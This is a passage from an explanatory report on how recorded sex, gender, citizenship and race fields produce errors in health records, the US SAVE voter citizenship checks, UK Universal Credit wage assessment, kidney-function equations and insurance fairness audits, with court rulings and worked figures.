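Only 36 patients had "choose not to disclose" on record, compared with 37,371 whose field was blank. This suggests that most of the blanks are there because nobody asked the patient. Some may be refusals, though, because a clerk can leave the field empty when a patient declines to answer.

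Patients have good reasons not to answer. Participants in the Chicago focus groups pointed out that their answers go first to a receptionist, who may be a stranger or a neighbour, and that gender may have nothing to do with the visit. One young woman feared that a registration clerk might later point her out in public. After another participant told emergency staff her sex assigned at birth, a janitor, three students and four doctors came into her room while she waited.

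Insurance billing can pass information from health records to employers. One man said his employer fired him after its human resources department received an insurance invoice for his Pap smear. The harm came from disclosing a correct record to the wrong people, and a more detailed record would have revealed more about him.

These accounts come from 30 people recruited through clinics, social spaces and Facebook, so they cannot show how common such experiences are. Within this group, white participants described less serious consequences than Black transgender women, immigrants and people with HIV. If patients respond by withholding answers, the gaps in the data will be largest for the groups that face the most discrimination.

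Participants wanted a "decline to answer" option on both questions, and some preferred to discuss the matter privately with a doctor. Requiring answers would fill the blank fields, but some of the answers would be false, and some patients might leave without treatment.

### A laboratory that insisted on an answer

A Canadian case shows what can happen when staff treat a sex field as compulsory. In *Moses and others v. Lifelabs LP and another*, the British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal ruled on 29 October 2026 against LifeLabs, a private medical laboratory company, and its subsidiary Excelleris Technologies (BC Human Rights Tribunal, *Recently released decisions*, 2026). The case concerned three patients who visited clinics in Vancouver and Burnaby in 2019.

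Noa Moses, who is non-binary, went for a blood test. According to The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026), staff told Moses to choose male or female and discussed the matter near a waiting area where other patients could hear. The staff offered to phone Moses's doctor to ask which marker to use but couldn't reach the doctor, then refused to draw blood until Moses picked one.

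The phone call was a sensible form of abstention, but staff planned to ask the wrong question. They wanted a value for the sex field, and neither permitted value described Moses. A laboratory needs to know which reference range applies to the test, and a doctor can answer that for a non-binary patient.

LifeLabs refused to update the gender marker of another patient, Devan Snow, and used Snow's sex assigned at birth. CityNews' *B.C. lab ordered to pay $32K for misgendering transgender, non-binary patients* (2026) reports that a third patient was misgendered in the company's laboratory reports and skipped necessary cancer screening to avoid being misgendered again.

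The tribunal awarded the three patients a combined C$32,000 for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, plus compensation for lost wages and the cost of expert evidence. Tribunal member Theressa Etmanski accepted that a patient's sex may be medically relevant to laboratory work, but found no evidence that the company's standard was "medically necessary or justified".

The ruling leaves a laboratory free to ask about sex when a test depends on it, but a general belief that laboratories need the information was not enough to defend a rule that turned patients away. That distinction matters for other organisations that require a sex marker. A company would have a stronger defence if it could name the tests affected and show that it had no less harmful way to choose a reference range.

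Etmanski ordered LifeLabs to update its policies and staff training on gender identity and to give transgender and non-binary patients a private space to discuss it. These measures address how staff treated the patients, but they would not by themselves give the laboratory's software a way to handle a patient who is neither M nor F.

### Programs that still read the old field

A new field helps only the programs that read it. A hospital with an organ inventory can rewrite its own screening reminders to use the inventory, but the hospital does not control the software of its laboratory, its pharmacy or the patient's insurer.

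*Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records* describes an earlier case study of a clinic that sent patients' two-step answers to outside organisations. Some of those organisations ignored the gender identity and chose pronouns and forms of address from the birth sex, so patients could still receive letters addressed to the wrong sex despite the clinic's better questions. The clinic's reports also labelled as transgender some men who did not describe themselves that way, and listed non-binary patients as cisgender.

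Sending more detail can therefore cause new errors. Under the old system, an outside organisation might have received only an M for a transgender man and addressed him correctly. Once the clinic also sends his birth sex, a program that reads the wrong column will address him as a woman in letters and reveal that he is transgender to whoever opens them.

A learned model also may not use the new information. At Rush, the gender identity field singled out about 100 of 49,314 patients. If a model's predictions were wrong for all 100 and the field corrected every one, its overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Training that rewards overall accuracy gives little weight to a column that is usually blank and rarely changes the prediction. To notice the model's errors for transgender patients, its builders would have to measure them separately.

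Insurance claims have a simpler problem, which is that the standard claim form has no field for organs. In the earlier illustration, an insurer's edit rejected 600 valid claims for patients with an M on file. However well clinics keep their organ inventories, the insurer will refuse all 600 unless the clinics add an override code or change the M. If the insurer could read the inventories, and clinics had completed them for a quarter of those patients, it would accept 150 of the claims and still refuse 450.

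## Citizenship checks and benefit months: audits and court rulings

Sex-conflict edits have no published error rate, but two government systems have been examined more closely. In the United States, a federal service flags possible noncitizens on voter rolls. Election officials and researchers have followed up on the people it flagged, and in the best sample so far, 22 per cent were citizens. In Britain, a benefit calculation counted two months' wages as one month's, even though every entry in the claimants' records was correct. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the government had acted irrationally by leaving the problem in place.

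### Which records SAVE reads

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the American service, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). SAVE began in 1987 as a way for benefit offices to check an immigrant's status. Election offices could also use it but rarely did. According to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), this was because each query cost money, covered one person, and needed an immigration number that election offices seldom have.

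USCIS removed these obstacles in 2025. It dropped the fee, let states upload thousands of records at once, and accepted Social Security numbers or just their last four digits. It also connected SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the State Department. SAVE could now return an answer for citizens born in the United States, whom it had not covered before. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

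SAVE searches other agencies' databases and has no master list of citizens. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) describes SAVE's results as generally accurate but dependent on databases that may be wrong or out of date.

Suppose a woman moved to the United States in 2009 and got a Social Security number to work. SSA correctly recorded her as a noncitizen. She naturalised in 2018 and registered to vote, but SSA updates her citizenship record only if she or another agency reports the change. When her state uploads its voter roll to SAVE, the system finds her listed as a noncitizen in SSA's file. It may still find her naturalisation in DHS's own records, but if it doesn't, it flags her.

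USCIS warned in a fact sheet, which it later took down, that SAVE might not confirm the citizenship of someone "not designated as a U.S. citizen in SSA records", according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026).

According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS told Congress that the most common wrong flags involve two groups. People in the first were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of it, so there may be no correct entry anywhere for SAVE to find. People in the second arrived as children with permanent residence and became citizens automatically through a parent, but no one updated their files, so their entries are out of date, like that of the woman in the example.

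### What a state does with a flag

When SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, it is meant to leave the question open, and the state is supposed to inquire further. The fact sheet required states to take additional steps before removing a voter if SAVE returned any response other than "United States Citizen." The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that states' agreements with USCIS also require them to give the voter a chance to prove citizenship.

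Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and in October 2025 announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens". It sent the names to the counties and told them to investigate. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes one of the flagged voters, Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become a citizen as a teenager more than ten years earlier. His county gave him 30 days to produce a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate. If he missed the deadline, the county would cancel his registration, but it would reinstate him immediately if he showed the document later.

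This is a nuisance for a citizen who has a passport at hand, but it is worse for someone who has moved and never sees the letter, or who learns of the cancellation at the polling place. The procedure also leaves a misleading record, because the county's files don't distinguish citizens who don't reply from noncitizens who don't reply. Counting everyone whose registration was cancelled as a confirmed noncitizen would repeat the mistake of treating an uncontested insurance refusal as correct.

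Some states acted before the inquiry was over. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that flagged voters in Missouri temporarily lost the ability to vote while officials checked them. The two newsrooms counted hundreds of wrong results there, and dozens of county clerks had complained about the errors. DHS had to send corrected results to five states.

SAVE also relied on agencies to follow up in its original use, verifying immigration status for benefits. This safeguard protected people only when officials requested a further check. GAO's 2017 audit, *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, examined how often benefit agencies failed to request one when SAVE had asked them to.

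### How many flags were wrong

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the most useful examination of SAVE in December 2026. Two months earlier, Friedman and Orey of the center had described the project as an attempt to measure both SAVE's accuracy and the work it creates for election officials. The project used evidence from the election offices that had received the flags. Four jurisdictions had data detailed enough to compare SAVE's results with what officials eventually learned about each voter.

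News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of flagged people turned out to be citizens. Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026) gives the share as "at least one in five" and says hundreds of citizens were affected. "At least" is accurate if some flagged voters never answered, since a few of them were probably citizens too.

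The 22 per cent figure is sound for the four jurisdictions but a rough guide elsewhere, because they are not a random sample of the country. Offices that keep careful records may also be better at finding mistakes, and a state with many recently naturalised voters will probably have more wrong flags than one with few.

County checks in Texas produced lower numbers, but they were less complete. The election news outlet Votebeat asked 24 counties, and those that replied had confirmed at least 33 citizens on the state's list. The Texas Tribune later counted at least 87 citizens in 29 counties, or 3 per cent of the 2,724 names on the list. Both counts are minimums because they include only voters whom a county had already confirmed as citizens. The rest of the list consisted of noncitizens, people who hadn't answered and people whose counties hadn't finished checking or hadn't replied.

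Votebeat also found that Texas had skipped a simple check of its own records before counties sent out letters. At least 218 of the flagged people had registered through the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and should have had proof of their citizenship on file. Searching those files would not have settled every case, because the department makes mistakes too, but it would have spared some citizens from having to find documents.

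Utah checked more than 2 million records in April 2026 and, according to Friedman and Orey, found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens. Montana's first check flagged 23 records. The Montana Secretary of State's *First check with verification tool flags multiple voter records as potential non-citizens* calls these results preliminary, so 23 is not a count of confirmed noncitizens.

DHS has also published much larger totals, which should be kept separate from these. In July 2026 it claimed that four states had 250,000 noncitizens on their voter rolls. ABC News could not establish whether SAVE had produced the number, and Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) report in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* that the department later told states the data were preliminary. Rivas reports in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* that state officials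 looked into 185 voters whom DHS had named and found that all were citizens.

In Georgia, the problem involved a different field, registration status. DHS listed about 2,500 noncitizen voters there, but Groves (2026) reports in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most had the status "pending", meaning they had applied to register but were not on the roll. A count of registered voters should have excluded them, whatever their citizenship.

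### Wrong flags and wrongly flagged voters

The error rate among people flagged by SAVE is easily misstated as a rate among all voters. For example, according to the subheading of Nissenbaum's article, SAVE "improperly flags at least one in five voters as noncitizens", but the one in five refers to people whom SAVE had flagged. If it referred to all voters, Texas alone would have had more than 3.6 million wrong flags instead of a list of 2,724 names.

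The government's totals allow a rough estimate of the other rate. In its September 2026 application to the Supreme Court, it said that more than 65 million voters had been checked since May 2025 and 28,635 had been flagged.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checked voters who were flagged | 28,635 ÷ 65 million | 0.044% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | Finding from four jurisdictions | 22% |
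| Share of checked voters wrongly flagged | 22% of 0.044% | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

Nobody has shown that the 22 per cent holds nationally, but if it did, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. Both percentages would then describe the same 6,300 people because, as with the screening edit, they have different denominators.

An average over all voters also doesn't show which voters are wrongly flagged most often. A citizen born in Ohio is unlikely to have an old record as a noncitizen. If one in ten of the checked voters had naturalised and all the wrong flags fell on them, their risk would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the average, and the risk for everyone else would be zero. In practice, citizens born abroad to American parents also get flagged, but a state that wants to know whether SAVE treats its voters fairly would still have to calculate the rate for naturalised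 citizens separately.

### The department's defence

USCIS told Congress that SAVE has a "high accuracy" rate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this rate, which fell from 99 to 98 per cent after the expansion, applies to manual checks. USCIS makes these when its records don't support someone's claim to be a citizen.

A 98 per cent accuracy rate is compatible with 22 per cent of flags being wrong. Suppose staff manually check 1,000 people, correctly confirm 909 as citizens and flag the other 91. If 20 of those 91 are citizens, staff have made the right decision in 980 cases out of 1,000, but 22 per cent of the flags are wrong. These numbers are invented, and USCIS's categories may not match those of the four jurisdictions, but the example shows why a county clerk can't tell from the official rate how far to trust her list of flagged people.

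The better defence is that SAVE only has to be good enough to choose whom to investigate. The Bipartisan Policy Center partly agrees with the government, saying that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole judge of citizenship but has value as an initial screen. Reducing 65 million voters to fewer than 29,000 names makes individual investigation possible, and most of the people flagged in the four jurisdictions were not found to be citizens. But a 22 per cent error rate is tolerable only if states investigate each flag before cancelling a registration.

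States can do worse with cruder methods. In 2024, Alabama tried to remove supposed noncitizens from its voter rolls, but a judge halted the programme after many of the people removed proved to be citizens (NPR, 2025).

### The Supreme Court's order

The legal dispute over SAVE has been mainly about privacy. In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., blocked the expanded version because it pooled and disclosed personal data in ways that violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. She also found that some states were removing citizens based on inaccurate information. A federal judge in Florida then ordered the government to keep the system available to four states. DHS said it was trying to comply with both rulings.

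On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use the expanded SAVE system again while the case continues. Federal law forbids states to remove voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election, but it allows inquiries into individuals. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the majority held that the lower court's order prevented the government from using SAVE for those individual inquiries, which made it harder to help states before the midterm elections.

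Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. States might cancel their registrations or make them prove their citizenship before voting.

The order is temporary and contains no finding that SAVE is accurate. Its reasoning fits the evidence in one respect, because a fallible screen is best suited to individual inquiries. The dissenters worried that states might not use SAVE that way, and Missouri's experience gave them some reason to.

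### Repairing the Social Security file

Many wrong flags come from a Social Security Administration (SSA) file that the government has started to correct. *Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers* (2026) reports that by October SSA had added citizenship information to about 25 million records that lacked it and was correcting another 8.5 million with an inaccurate citizenship status. These two groups make up about 6 and 2 per cent of SSA's nearly 390 million records.

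SSA didn't say in its announcement how many of the 8.5 million errors listed citizens as noncitizens and how many did the reverse, and many of the records may belong to people who have died or never registered to vote. Still, the total is about 300 times the number of voters SAVE had flagged. Most of the errors evidently never led to a flag, presumably because the people weren't on the rolls that states uploaded or because SAVE found their correct status in another database.

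SSA also introduced stronger controls on manual data entry, which suggests that some of the 8.5 million were typing mistakes and not old values.

The repair could make errors look confirmed. SSA filled the 25 million gaps with data from SAVE, and SAVE reads SSA's file when it checks a voter. A man who became a citizen as a child through his mother, for example, might still be listed as a permanent resident in his DHS record. If SSA copies that status into his blank field, he will be worse off than if the field had stayed blank, because both agencies' records will list him as a noncitizen. An official might take the match for confirmation, although both entries come from one out-of-date record.

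A single clean-up also goes out of date, because people naturalise all the time. For a lasting repair, DHS would have to notify SSA whenever someone becomes a citizen. People who never obtained a record of their citizenship would still have to bring documents. In all these cases, though, "citizen" is a permitted value and correctly describes the person. Once every database that SAVE reads has that value, the next check gives the right answer.

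### Two paydays in one month

Such a correction would not have helped the claimants in the British case. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, including many who have jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it over one-month assessment periods, which begin on the same day of each month. Employers report wages electronically to the tax authority whenever they pay someone. At the end of each period, the department's program adds up the wages received during it and reduces the benefit accordingly.

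Some claimants, including those with children, can earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before their benefit is reduced. In 2020 the benefit fell by 63p for each pound of take-home pay above that amount.

A hypothetical claimant with a child has a full benefit of £1,200 a month and a work allowance of £300. Her take-home pay of £1,000 is due on the 28th of each month, and her assessment periods run from the 28th to the 27th. In March 2020 the 28th was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday the 27th.

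| Assessment period | Wages received | Wages above the allowance | Reduction at 63% | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January to 27 February | £1,000 | £700 | £441 | £759 |
| 28 February to 27 March | £2,000 | £1,700 | £1,071 | £129 |
| 28 March to 27 April | £0 | £0 | £0 | £1,200 |

The program counts two payments in the second period and none in the third, so her benefit drops from £759 to £129, then jumps to £1,200. She could smooth out part of the swing by budgeting the early wages carefully, but she would still lose money overall. She receives £1,329 in benefit over these two periods, £189 less than the £1,518 she would have received over two ordinary ones. The difference is 63 per cent of the £300 allowance, which she could not use in the period without wages.

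The same thing would have happened again in June and November that year, when the 28th also fell on a weekend. The three early paydays would have cost her £567 in total, with no change in her job, hours or pay.

### The Johnson ruling

Four working single mothers with this problem took the department to court. One was Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady whose payday fell at the edge of her assessment period. The High Court ruled for them in January 2019, finding that the department had misread its own regulations. The court thought the wording allowed the department to consider which month the wages were for.

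In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, decided in June 2020, the Court of Appeal rejected that reading. The regulations counted wages in the period when the claimant received them, and the program had applied them correctly, but the mothers still won. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, held that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for people whose regular monthly pay arrived early because of a weekend or bank holiday.

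English courts seldom find a benefit rule to be one that no reasonable minister could have made, but several features of this case persuaded the court. The losses were substantial for people on low incomes, and they recurred. They also depended on the day a person happened to claim, so two colleagues with the same wages could receive different amounts over a year. This result undermined the benefit's aims of rewarding work and resembling a monthly salary, and the department could offer no policy reason for wanting it.

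The department argued that Universal Credit can handle millions of claims because its software applies one rule to the employer's figures. It said that changing the software would take time and money, and that having staff adjust awards by hand would undermine the savings from automation. It also argued that any fixed period has cutoff dates, and that some people will always be disadvantaged by where they fall.

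This argument is strong against a general demand for fairer periods. It was weaker here because the group was easy to define and its problem easy to predict. The program already had the date and amount of every payment, and it is known years in advance which paydays will fall on a weekend. The court accepted that a solution would cost something, but it did not accept that the cost could justify leaving these claimants without a solution.

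The government changed the regulations from 16 November 2020. If a claimant has a regular monthly wage and two payments fall in one assessment period, the department may now treat one of them as belonging to another period. For the claimant in the example, it could move the payment of 27 March into the next period. She would then have £1,000 of wages in each period and receive £759 both times.

### Why a correct record did not help

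Johnson's difficulty was a categorical misspecification, because the system used wages received between two fixed dates to measure what someone earns in a month. An auditor who compared her file with her bank statements would have found the right wages on the right dates and scored it 100 per cent accurate. Entering the true value solves the problem for a naturalised voter, but Johnson's file was already correct, so only a different rule about what to count could change the result.

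The tax authority's guidance to employers offers another way to avoid the double count. It tells those who pay early because of a weekend to report the usual payday instead of the actual one, which changes the meaning of the date field from the day the money arrived to the day it was due. This works if every employer follows the guidance, but a conscientious payroll clerk who entered the actual date would bring the problem back.

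The 2020 amendment fixed one mismatch but kept the month as the unit of assessment. It does not cover people paid every four weeks, who have 13 paydays a year but only 12 assessment periods, so one period must contain two payments.

That pattern caused a different kind of loss for Sharon Pantellerisco, who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. Britain limits the total benefits a household can receive, but it exempted people who earned at least the monthly equivalent of 16 hours a week at that wage, or about 69 hours' pay. Her employer paid her every four weeks, so in 11 periods out of 12 the program counted only one payment, for 64 hours, and applied the limit. She would have been exempt all year if her employer had paid the same annual wage in 12 monthly instalments. The High Court found this irrational in 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2021, leaving the rule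 in place.

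## Tests of equations and models that use recorded sex and race

Officials wrote the rules that SAVE and Universal Credit apply, but many medical and insurance systems use formulas that researchers fitted to data. Category fields can cause errors in these formulas too. An equation for estimating kidney function, published in 2009, raised its result by 15.9 per cent for patients recorded as Black, which delayed some of them in qualifying for a transplant. US hospitals have since corrected the waiting times of more than 21,000 people. The replacement equation ignores race but still depends heavily on the sex field. Auditors have a related problem when they infer race from names and addresses. In a 2026 test on car insurance, this method overstated the price gap between Black and white residents by 29 per cent.

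### A multiplier for patients recorded as Black

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they give the patient a tracer and time how quickly it leaves the body. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

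In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that clinical guidelines adopted. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is:

`estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black`

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68 has an estimated GFR of 18.0 if he is recorded as not Black and 20.9 if he is recorded as Black. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20. With this blood test result, he therefore qualifies only if he is recorded as not Black.

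With the multiplier, he doesn't qualify until his unadjusted estimate falls below 17.3. If that estimate drops by two points a year, his waiting time starts about 16 months late.

### The arguments over the multiplier

The multiplier had a statistical basis. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how CKD-EPI pooled ten studies that had measured GFR directly, then used regression to find which variables predicted it. At the same creatinine level, Black participants had a higher average GFR, so an equation without race underestimated it. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine.

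Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, using data from 1,248 American patients with chronic kidney disease. They fitted several equations to 844 of the patients and tested them on the other 404. Every equation used age and sex, and the table shows what else each one used.

| Other inputs | Median underestimate for Black patients | Estimates within 10% of measured GFR, Black patients |
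|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 3.99 | 31% |
| Creatinine and race | 1.11 | 42% |
| Creatinine and genetic ancestry | 1.33 | 42% |
| Cystatin C | 0.33 | 41% |

Underestimating kidney function can lead a doctor to diagnose kidney disease in someone who doesn't have it, or to withhold a drug that is unsafe only for people with failing kidneys.

The main objection to the multiplier is that race stands in for something nobody has identified. Hsu and colleagues tried to replace race with body measurements and the amount of creatinine in patients' urine. In their data, Black patients had a GFR 12.8 per cent higher than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Allowing for several of these factors reduced the difference only to 8.7 per cent, so muscle and body size seem to explain about a third of it. Doctors don't know what causes the rest, so they can't tell whether it applies to a particular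 patient.

The evidence for race adjustment was also weaker than its wide use suggested. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the practice to a 1999 equation, which relied on a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black patients.

The difficulty is clearest for patients of mixed ancestry. Suppose the 50-year-old has one Black and one white parent. Hsu and colleagues counted people who identified as Black and multiracial as Black, so he would get the full multiplier, for an estimate of 20.9. They also found that creatinine rose by 1.3 per cent for each additional 10 per cent of African ancestry. If his genetic ancestry is 40 per cent African, his creatinine should be about 5 per cent higher than that of a man with the same kidney function and no African ancestry. A multiplier of about 1.06 would offset this and give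 an estimate of 19.2, which is under the threshold.

Half of the Black participants had between 74.5 and 88.3 per cent African ancestry, and half of the others had between 0.1 and 2.0 per cent. The study therefore had few people with intermediate African ancestry like his, so even the figure of 19.2 is a guess, interpolated between two distant clusters. The race field is misspecified for him even if he answers truthfully.

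Nobody should have to choose a race for this man to estimate his GFR. When the two possible estimates fall on either side of a threshold, his doctor could measure his GFR directly or test for cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter. Hsu and colleagues found practically no difference in cystatin C between Black and other patients with the same GFR, age and sex. Their table shows that an equation using cystatin C without race was about as accurate for Black patients as the one with race.

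### What replaced the multiplier

In 2020, two US kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race. CKD-EPI then dropped the race term from its creatinine equation and refitted the equation to the original data. For the 50-year-old, the 2021 version gives 19.2 regardless of his recorded race.

Refitting is different from just deleting the multiplier. If a laboratory deletes it, estimates fall for Black patients and stay the same for everyone else. The refitted equation spreads the error over both groups. Its developers compared the options using 4,050 people who were not in the original data:

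| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 version with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 version with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 version | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021 version with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The 2021 creatinine equation was wrong by about as much as the old one for Black participants, but in the opposite direction. It was less accurate than the old one for everyone else, and the difference in error between the two groups grew from about 3 points to more than 7.

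Whether this is an improvement depends on how doctors use the result. An estimate that is too low helps a patient get onto the transplant list sooner but might deny him a full dose of a useful drug. The figures are medians for a sample of mostly healthier people. Only 14 of its 579 Black participants had a measured GFR under 30, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors near the transplant threshold of 20. The strongest result is that adding cystatin C removed most of the error for Black participants without using their race.

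### Correcting the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, required race-neutral estimates from 27 July 2022. That didn't help Black patients who were already on the list with a late start date. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that eligible patients can be given the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), hospitals had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to review their lists and submit the corrections.

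HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting times corrected by June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had a transplant during the study period. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy change and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

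Researchers were surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. HealthDay's totals imply about 37 per cent, so the two figures are probably based on different counts of candidates. Some patients had no lost time to restore, because nobody diagnosed their kidney disease until their kidneys had failed. Others may not have received a correction because their hospitals lacked the staff to search old records.

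At one transplant centre, missing records were the most common reason that eligible patients did not receive a correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients. A correction was made for 109, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory documents. Another 26 had left the list, 26 already had a transplant and nine had died. The corrections ranged from one month to 21 years.

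A hospital can easily correct an old estimate by dividing it by 1.159, but it needs the old result to show when the patient would have qualified, and that result may be in another hospital's files. OPTN has kept the process open, and its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) updated the rules for these corrections from 10 September 2025.

### The sex field and laboratory ranges

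The 2021 equation still uses the patient's sex. If a clerk changes the 50-year-old's record from M to F, his estimate falls from 19.2 to 14.4. This 25 per cent drop is larger than any change the race multiplier made.

For a transgender patient who takes hormones, it may be unclear which estimate is more accurate. Irwig (2020), in *Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?*, suggests checking whether the choice of sex would change an important decision, such as the dose of a medicine. In this example both estimates are below 20, so the choice does not affect eligibility for the transplant list. The choice would matter for a drug that doctors avoid when GFR is below 15.

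Laboratories have a similar problem with reference ranges, the spans of results they treat as normal. Most tests have one range for everyone, but some have separate male and female ranges. Irwig discusses a proposal to use the range for the patient's affirmed gender once hormone treatment has begun, except in tests that depend on particular organs. Under this proposal, a laboratory would compare the haemoglobin of a transgender woman on oestrogen with the female range, because hormones affect the production of red blood cells. It would use the male range for her troponin, a protein that doctors test for signs of heart damage, because people who have been through male puberty generally have larger hearts.

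One blood sample may therefore need both ranges, which a single sex field doesn't allow. The sex parameter for clinical use was designed for such cases. Under the proposal, the doctor who orders the test would choose its value, because the doctor should know which organs the patient has and how long she has taken hormones. Irwig objects that ordering different ranges for different tests may be impractical, and that many doctors don't know which results hormones alter.

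Irwig suggests that the laboratory report both ranges instead. This is simple and avoids a false appearance of certainty. It works less well if software acts on the result automatically, because a haemoglobin level can be normal in one range and low in the other. The program would then have to pass the case to a doctor.

Sometimes neither the male nor the female range fits. Oestrogen treatment modestly raises levels of the hormone prolactin, and Irwig notes that the rise is rarely important. A laboratory that uses either standard range may flag a harmless result as abnormal. To set a suitable range, researchers would have to measure prolactin in many patients on oestrogen.

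### Three mistakes in medical machine learning

A learned model can hide these choices because its builders may never explicitly decide what the sex field means. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) identifies three common mistakes.

They call the first "sex confusion", a failure to work out what sex means in a particular dataset. A field labelled "sex" might hold a patient's sex at birth, legal sex or gender identity. Its meaning can also shift over time. If a state makes it easier to change identity documents, more transgender women in its hospitals will have an F on file, even though nobody has altered the software.

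"Sex obsession" is the belief that sex, usually as assigned at birth, is the relevant fact for most purposes. Albert and Delano think this is especially risky in models that predict who might benefit from medicine to prevent HIV. In one such model, by Marcus and colleagues, being recorded as male was among the six most predictive inputs, and the model failed to identify any cases among patients recorded as female. HIV risk depends on anatomy and sexual practices that an M or F doesn't describe, and a transgender woman could have either letter on her record. Marcus and colleagues couldn't test the model by gender identity because too few transgender patients had new diagnoses.

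"Sex/gender slippage" means treating sex and gender as interchangeable. In a 2017 model of suicide risk by Walsh and colleagues, "gender" was a significant predictor. The hospital system that supplied the data only began collecting specific information on gender identity that year, so the field almost certainly held something other than gender identity. The mistake matters because transgender people have a higher risk of suicide, and a model without data on gender identity can't learn that pattern directly.

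Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper on health records that explained how hospitals had collected the sex data. They considered the underlying data too poorly documented to draw conclusions about bias in the models. *Sex Trouble* is a perspective article built around chosen examples, and it doesn't measure how often these mistakes lead to wrong treatment.

Developers can test for some of these errors without knowing how a hospital filled in the sex field. They could take 200 records with notes stating that the patient has a cervix, run each record through the model twice, once with M and once with F, and count how often its advice on cervical screening changes. The advice should never change, because the notes already contain the relevant fact. The same test works for a language model that reads the notes as text. The developers could then delete the statement about the cervix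 and check that the system asks about the patient's anatomy instead of inferring it from the M or F.

### Inferring race to check for discrimination

The tests so far use the category as an input. Auditors also use it to compare how a system treats different groups, but they often have to guess which group a person belongs to. US lenders generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, and insurers often lack it too. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test that would have required life insurers to infer customers' race from their names and addresses. Insurers would then have used regression to compare outcomes between racial groups, after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A large enough gap would have led to further tests.

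Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examined how inferred race affects such an audit. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance price for their ZIP code, age group and gender, assuming a clean driving record and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then ran the audit twice, first with self-reported race and then with race inferred from first name, surname and address.

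The inference method gives each person a probability for every racial group, and the audit assigns them to the most probable group. This labelled 65 per cent of Black voters as Black and 32 per cent as white. The 73.9 per cent that Xin and colleagues report as the accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

With self-reported race, Black voters' prices were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' prices. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, the researchers replaced each person's price with the average for their self-reported race. The people labelled Black then averaged $2.08 more than self-reported white voters, because about a fifth of them were white. The people labelled white averaged $0.37 more, because many of them were Black or belonged to another group with higher prices. The gap between the labelled groups was $1.71, about a third less than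 with self-reported race.

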